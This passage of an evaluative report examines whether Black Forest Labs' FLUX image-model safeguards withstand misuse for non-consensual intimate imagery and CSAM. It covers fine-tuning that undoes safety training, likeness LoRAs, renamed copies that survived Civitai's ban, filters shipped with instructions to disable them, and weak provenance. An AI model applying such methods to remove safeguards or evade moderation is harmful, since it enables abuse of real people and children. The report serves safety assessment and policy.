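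The scores are more useful for ranking methods than for judging how much safety was lost. A score of 0.15 corresponds, under the paper's formula, to a rise of less than two points on a 100-point scale of harmful output.

In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a safety edit to FLUX.1 [schnell], a fast open version of FLUX.1. Of 50 prompts labelled unsafe, 11 led to unsafe pictures from the original model, 3 after the edit and 7 after later fine-tuning. With so few prompts, the rise from 3 to 7 could be chance. The researchers applied the edit themselves, so the result does not show how durable the company's safeguards are.

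Some newer methods prepare a model for later training. ResAlign, which Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, developed, simulates fine-tuning while it suppresses unsafe content. It looks for weights *θ* that minimise

*H*(*θ*) + *αR*(*θ*) + *β*[*H*(*θ*′) − *H*(*θ*)]

Here *H* measures harmful ability, *R* measures damage to ordinary ability, and *θ*′ is the weights after the simulated fine-tuning. *α* and *β* set how much each part counts. The term in square brackets penalises any harmful ability that comes back. In the researchers' tests, ResAlign preserved more safety than earlier methods across many kinds of fine-tuning, including some with harmful pictures in the data. *Patronus* (2025) describes a related defence that simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model on unsafe pictures and adjusts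 the model's weights so that the attempt fails.

A real attacker may behave differently from a simulated one. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four other defences on art styles and image classes. Protection weakened substantially, and sometimes vanished, when the later training differed from what the defender had assumed. Black Forest Labs does not say whether its safety fine-tuning includes any preparation of this kind.

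### Expertise, data and computing power

The two training studies support a weak version of Black Forest Labs' claim that its safeguards raise the expertise, data and computing power an abuser needs. In both, filtering made forbidden pictures harder to obtain through prompts but did not prevent them, and further training undid much of the benefit. The filtered model in *No Safe Dose* kept a small advantage after fine-tuning on harmless data. In the other study, models trained without pictures of children were almost as easy to abuse as the others after deliberate fine-tuning for misuse.

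Filtering forces an abuser to supply examples that an unfiltered model would already have learned from. But a thousand ordinary pictures were enough in the experiment with children, and pictures of adult nudity are lawful in many countries and easy to find. That experiment also needed very little computing power. FLUX.2 models are larger and would take longer to train, though Black Forest Labs promotes the [klein] base models partly as practical to fine-tune. Creţu and colleagues report that tutorials and online services let people with little technical skill adapt an image model.

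That reasoning covers only filtering. Black Forest Labs also uses safety fine-tuning, and the two together may be harder to undo than either one alone. The results of Alam and colleagues also varied widely, so the company's method could be among the durable ones. Even a low barrier may deter casual abusers, an effect neither training study tried to measure.

A tester could check whether FLUX.2 is harder to modify for abuse than its rivals by fine-tuning each model on increasing amounts of a legal stand-in for abuse imagery and recording how much training each needs before the suppressed ability returns. Black Forest Labs has published no such comparison.

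## What has been observed once weights are public

People have been able to download and modify FLUX since August 2024. Researchers have counted the modified versions that people share, and one group has tried to trace abusive images to the models that made them. Most of this evidence concerns FLUX.1, which came out before Black Forest Labs joined the IWF and before Cinder's tests.

### Models of identifiable people

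In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched Civitai and Hugging Face for model variants made to depict identifiable people. For ethical reasons, they did not generate any pictures. They relied on each model's metadata (its name, tags, description and download count).

By December 2024, Civitai hosted 34,439 model variants that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". Four-fifths were LoRAs, and together the variants had been downloaded 14.9 million times. Of the 100 most popular, 97 depicted women, one a man and two mixed groups. Uploaders used the tag loosely, including for someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

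Those totals cover every base model. To compare FLUX with Stable Diffusion, the researchers took variants from both sites with either name in the title, dropped the rarely downloaded ones and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand.

| | FLUX | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Variants examined | 4,358 | 10,991 |
| Depicting identifiable people | 1,271 (29%) | 810 (7.3%) |
| Share of these depicting women | 97.0% | 95.4% |
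| Downloads of these from Civitai | 721,705 | 759,049 |

People had downloaded likeness models based on FLUX and Stable Diffusion almost equally often, although FLUX had been available for only five months and Stable Diffusion for more than two years. Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai also jumped in August 2024, the month of FLUX's release. Hawkins and colleagues think FLUX's better pictures and cheap customisation drew people to it, which is plausible, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

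The hand-labelled set contains fewer than 1,900 likeness models from Civitai, compared with more than 34,000 under the celebrity tag, so the search by title and the popularity cut-off missed most of them. The percentages in this comparison could be too high or too low if FLUX users name the base model in their titles more or less often than Stable Diffusion users do.

These are also counts of models, not of abusive images. A model that depicts an actress can be used to make a harmless portrait, and some uploaders asked people not to use theirs for nudity. But 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy", and 130 of the FLUX variants depicted women who appear in adult content. Civitai already prohibited suggestive pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason not to advertise that use.

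NCII requires both a person's likeness and nudity, and a likeness model supplies only the likeness. Black Forest Labs' data filtering and fine-tuning mainly target nudity, so the number of likeness models can't show whether those measures worked. It does show how little effort it takes to produce a likeness. According to uploaders and tutorials, making a likeness model can take as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer. These are hobbyists' figures, and the 15 minutes comes from the title of a YouTube video, but the process would still be easy if it took an afternoon.

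### Counts that include FLUX.2

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, examined eight hosting sites using data up to 31 May 2026. They searched for 99 keywords and had the language model GPT-5 label the results based on their descriptions. Its labels matched those of human labellers about 90% of the time. They found 23,947 entries advertised for purposes that the sites prohibit or restrict, of which 1,844 were based on FLUX.1 and 116 on FLUX.2.

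Wang and colleagues use "harmful" broadly. About three-quarters of the entries involved sex or nudity, much of which may be lawful, and more than a third involved copyrighted characters or similar material. Only 935 offered the likeness of a real person, and 1,105 fell under "minors in sexual contexts", a category that does not appear to be limited to realistic pictures. The paper does not say how many entries in either group used FLUX. It also counts versions and copies separately and leaves out models that only edit pictures.

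The low figure for FLUX.2 could mean that its safeguards worked. It could also reflect that the model was new, with a largest version too big for most home computers and small versions that had been out for less than five months. Newness can't be the whole explanation, because Alibaba's Z-Image, released in the same month as FLUX.2 [dev], had 830 entries. But Z-Image runs on ordinary graphics cards, and without a count of harmless variants for each model, nobody can tell whether abusers in particular avoided FLUX.2 or hobbyists in general did.

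FLUX.2 is also hard to compare with FLUX.1 in its early months. Hawkins and colleagues found 1,271 FLUX.1 variants depicting real people after five months, but they used a different method, and Civitai has since banned such models.

Hunyuan Image 3.0 was the most vulnerable model in Cinder's tests, yet Wang and colleagues found only one entry based on any HunyuanImage model. Few people can run such a large model at home, which suggests that abusers consider hardware requirements as well as how often a model produces violating images. This bears on Black Forest Labs' argument about marginal risk.

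No published count appears to cover FLUX 3 Image Klein, which came out in October 2026.

### Abusive images traced to FLUX

For *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), Cui, Wu and Zhang collected posts over 41 days in early 2026 from an anonymous message board where users ask others to make sexual images of real people. They identified 15,902 such images and 8,203 videos.

A detector from Hive, which also supplies filters for Black Forest Labs' API, attributed 15.3% of the fully synthetic images, or roughly 2,000, to FLUX and 42% to the Stable Diffusion family. FLUX was also the base for 29.5% of the 4,216 modified models that users of the board linked to.

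This is the most direct published evidence that people use FLUX to make NCII, and the number on one board alone isn't trivial. But each attribution is only the model the detector rated most likely. The results don't distinguish FLUX.1 from FLUX.2, or original models from modified ones, so they can't show which safeguard failed or whether the model used had one.

Cui and colleagues also left 2,363 images out of the attribution. These were real photographs in which someone had altered only the clothed parts, and detectors often mistake such images for genuine ones. Black Forest Labs says it trains its editing models to resist this kind of image-to-image abuse, but FLUX's share of it is unknown.

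The researchers' classifier, which was 88% accurate on a test set, identified 55.8% of the people targeted as non-celebrities. Someone can now target a classmate or colleague with a single photograph and an editing model, without training or publishing a LoRA. Counts of celebrity models on public sites therefore miss much of the danger to private individuals.

### Civitai's ban and the copies that survived it

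Black Forest Labs expects moderation by Hugging Face and Civitai to limit the spread of harmful derivatives. Civitai tried such moderation on a large scale in 2025. In April, it banned several kinds of sexual content and made material depicting real people harder to find and to earn money from, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. In May, it banned models of real people altogether, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

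Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people under the ban, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. But users had organised to save copies before the deadline, and by July 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. The uploaders had given the copies generic names so that searches for the people depicted would not find them, and ran a separate website that matched each copy to the original model. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the models were still up more than a week after 404 Media's report.

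Other researchers found the same pattern. Wang and colleagues recorded a mass transfer of models to an archive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. Of the archive entries they collected, 997 (12%) were no longer on their original site. On the message board that Cui and colleagues studied, nearly all links to explicit models led to a single archive, and 63% of the models there had been deleted at least once from their original site. The higher figure makes sense because people need an archive more for models they can't get elsewhere.

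Moderation helps, but less than the number of deletions suggests. People browsing Civitai no longer see these models, and the 5,000 copies found on Hugging Face were a tenth of those deleted, though others may have been missed. Moderation can also stop models before they are published. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai for photorealistic depictions of minors, and the site had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM.

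The bland names seriously hinder Black Forest Labs' takedown requests, because the company has to find a model before it can request its removal. The 404 Media reporter found the copies by using the hashes of the deleted files, and hosting sites could do the same when files are uploaded. Wang and colleagues recommend that sites share such hashes. An exact hash stops matching if someone alters the file even slightly, so this would catch careless uploaders more often than determined ones.

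Black Forest Labs also has weaker grounds for requesting removal of a LoRA based on the Apache-licensed 4B models, since it would have to rely on the hosting site's rules or on the law. Payment companies, not a model developer, prompted the largest removal so far, which Civitai carried out when they threatened its income.

### Filters and consent gates on copied models

Wang and colleagues checked how often people who share harmful models include Safety Checker, an optional filter for image models in a widely used Hugging Face software library. Of 1,141 full models, 45 included it, and eight of those came with instructions for turning it off. Because these people had chosen to make harmful models, the result is little guide to how ordinary FLUX users behave, but they are the people a filter would have to stop.

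When Wang and colleagues gave 34 harmful prompts to each of six such models, the Safety Checker filter reacted to 17% of the attempts and the best of four other mechanisms to 96%. Black Forest Labs ships a different filter with FLUX.2. Still, whether standard moderation can remove nearly all remaining vulnerabilities, as the company states, depends heavily on which product a deployer picks.

Filters are more likely to work on hosted services, where the provider could check every request. Two commercial providers offered 3,930 of the harmful entries through their APIs, so customers did not need to run a model themselves.

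FLUX.2 [dev] also has a consent gate. The European Open Source AI Index lists its weights as gated on Hugging Face, which means that users must log in and accept conditions before downloading them. This gives the company a record of who agreed to the licence. But the gate applies only to that download page, so anyone who has downloaded the weights can upload them elsewhere without one. People who download that copy may never see the terms, since someone who republishes a model for abuse is unlikely to include the licence as required.

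### How well provenance records survive

Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young et al., 2026) is the fullest recent assessment of provenance technology. It covers signed metadata, invisible watermarks and fingerprints that match similar images. According to Redmondmag's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI Generated Media* (2026), the report found that people can strip or forge C2PA metadata, and that this metadata is less trustworthy when created on a user's own device, which lacks the security controls of a cloud service. Watermarks are also easier to remove or reverse-engineer when a consumer device adds them. So even a home user of FLUX who adds both metadata and watermarks gets weaker protection than a customer of a well-run hosted service.

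The researchers modelled 60 combinations of the three methods under realistic attacks. Only 20 gave what they call high-confidence authentication, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*. This requires either an intact C2PA record that matches the picture or a watermark that leads to a stored copy of the record. Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online* recommends linking the two.

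An intact record doesn't help viewers if websites ignore it. Indicator's *Tech platforms fail to label AI content* reports that five major platforms repeatedly failed to label AI content among 516 test posts. Labelling was still inconsistent in March 2026, when Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI (*AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*). Instagram recognised some pictures from Meta's own generator that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, according to *AI disclosure on social media* by IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry. The March audit did not include FLUX, but a FLUX image from Black Forest Labs' API depends on the same platforms to read its record.

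When provenance works, it can help the person depicted prove that a picture is fake, and it could also help investigators. In IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), analysts say they can sometimes recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the child and know the event never happened. But offenders have good reason to omit the provenance record.

A label identifying an image as AI-generated also does not show whether the person in it consented, and a sexual image can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows it is fake. The IWF cites a 2017 survey of people whose abuse had been photographed or filmed, in which nearly 70% constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen the images. A synthetic image with a real child's face can cause that child the same fear, even if it is labelled.

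### Outside judgments and the company's case

The IWF calls open-source systems "the tool of choice for offenders generating AI CSAM". Its analysts see offenders warn one another against cloud services because these might trace them, and in December 2025 they found 202 modified models on a single dark-web forum. LoRAs, which are add-on files that adapt a model, are hard to remove because they are small, work offline and are easy to share privately. The IWF's judgment is about open models in general, not FLUX. It welcomed Black Forest Labs as a member in 2025, but did not evaluate FLUX in doing so.

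Black Forest Labs says some of its safeguards are in the weights themselves. But the IWF is largely concerned with models that offenders have retrained, and the company has not measured how well FLUX.2's safeguards withstand retraining. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026), a study of paid requests on Civitai, found that most requests were for LoRAs. It describes LoRAs as a way to bypass a model's guardrails through training instead of prompting, and customers can reuse them long after the original request.

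In a checklist for developers, Thorn (2025) also advises them to audit models they have already released, add protections where needed and remove models that don't comply, such as those built to make CSAM. FLUX.1 was not built to make CSAM, but it has by far the most harmful variants of any generation in Wang and colleagues' count. Black Forest Labs says its safeguards draw on Thorn's recommendations and on guidance from American and British agencies, but it has published comparative test results only for FLUX.2.

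Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) write in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* that people have fine-tuned Stable Diffusion and FLUX into tens of thousands of variants designed to produce non-consensual intimate imagery. This overstates the study they cite. Hawkins and colleagues counted models of identifiable people, but not all of those models were sexual, and the study did not sort most of them by base model. Their main argument does not depend on the number. They argue that removing one model or app at a time achieves little while datasets, hosting sites, search engines, app stores and payment companies continue to support the rest.

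Governments have begun to act directly against the modified models. The British bill that became law in April 2026 set out an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI model for generating CSAM, and the European Parliament wants similar rules. Unlike a licence, such a law can apply to people who never agreed to any terms, though the police still have to find them.

Black Forest Labs argues that several layers of safeguards together can prevent "widespread misuse". It does not claim to prevent all misuse, so a single abusive LoRA does not refute its argument. But the company never says how much misuse would count as widespread. Without a threshold, neither the 116 FLUX.2 entries nor the roughly 2,000 images attributed to FLUX on one message board is enough to show whether the safeguards have worked.

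The company also defends openness as a basis for research, competition and security. Openness does help research, including research on safety. Outsiders were able to test whether a safety edit to FLUX.1 [schnell] survived fine-tuning only because they had the weights. A developer could give selected researchers access without publishing a model, but it would then decide who could examine it. On competition, Black Forest Labs said in February 2026 that it was the only European or American laboratory releasing leading open image models. If it stopped, users would turn to Chinese models that did worse in Cinder's tests.

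The large share of images from the Stable Diffusion family supports the company's argument that its releases add little marginal risk. But a release that gives people a new ability can add a great deal of harm even when older tools are widely available, as the growth in video suggests. The IWF found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that several open-source video models came out in 2025 and were instantly popular with offenders. For FLUX, the ability that needs monitoring is photo editing on cheap hardware, where the public counts are weakest.
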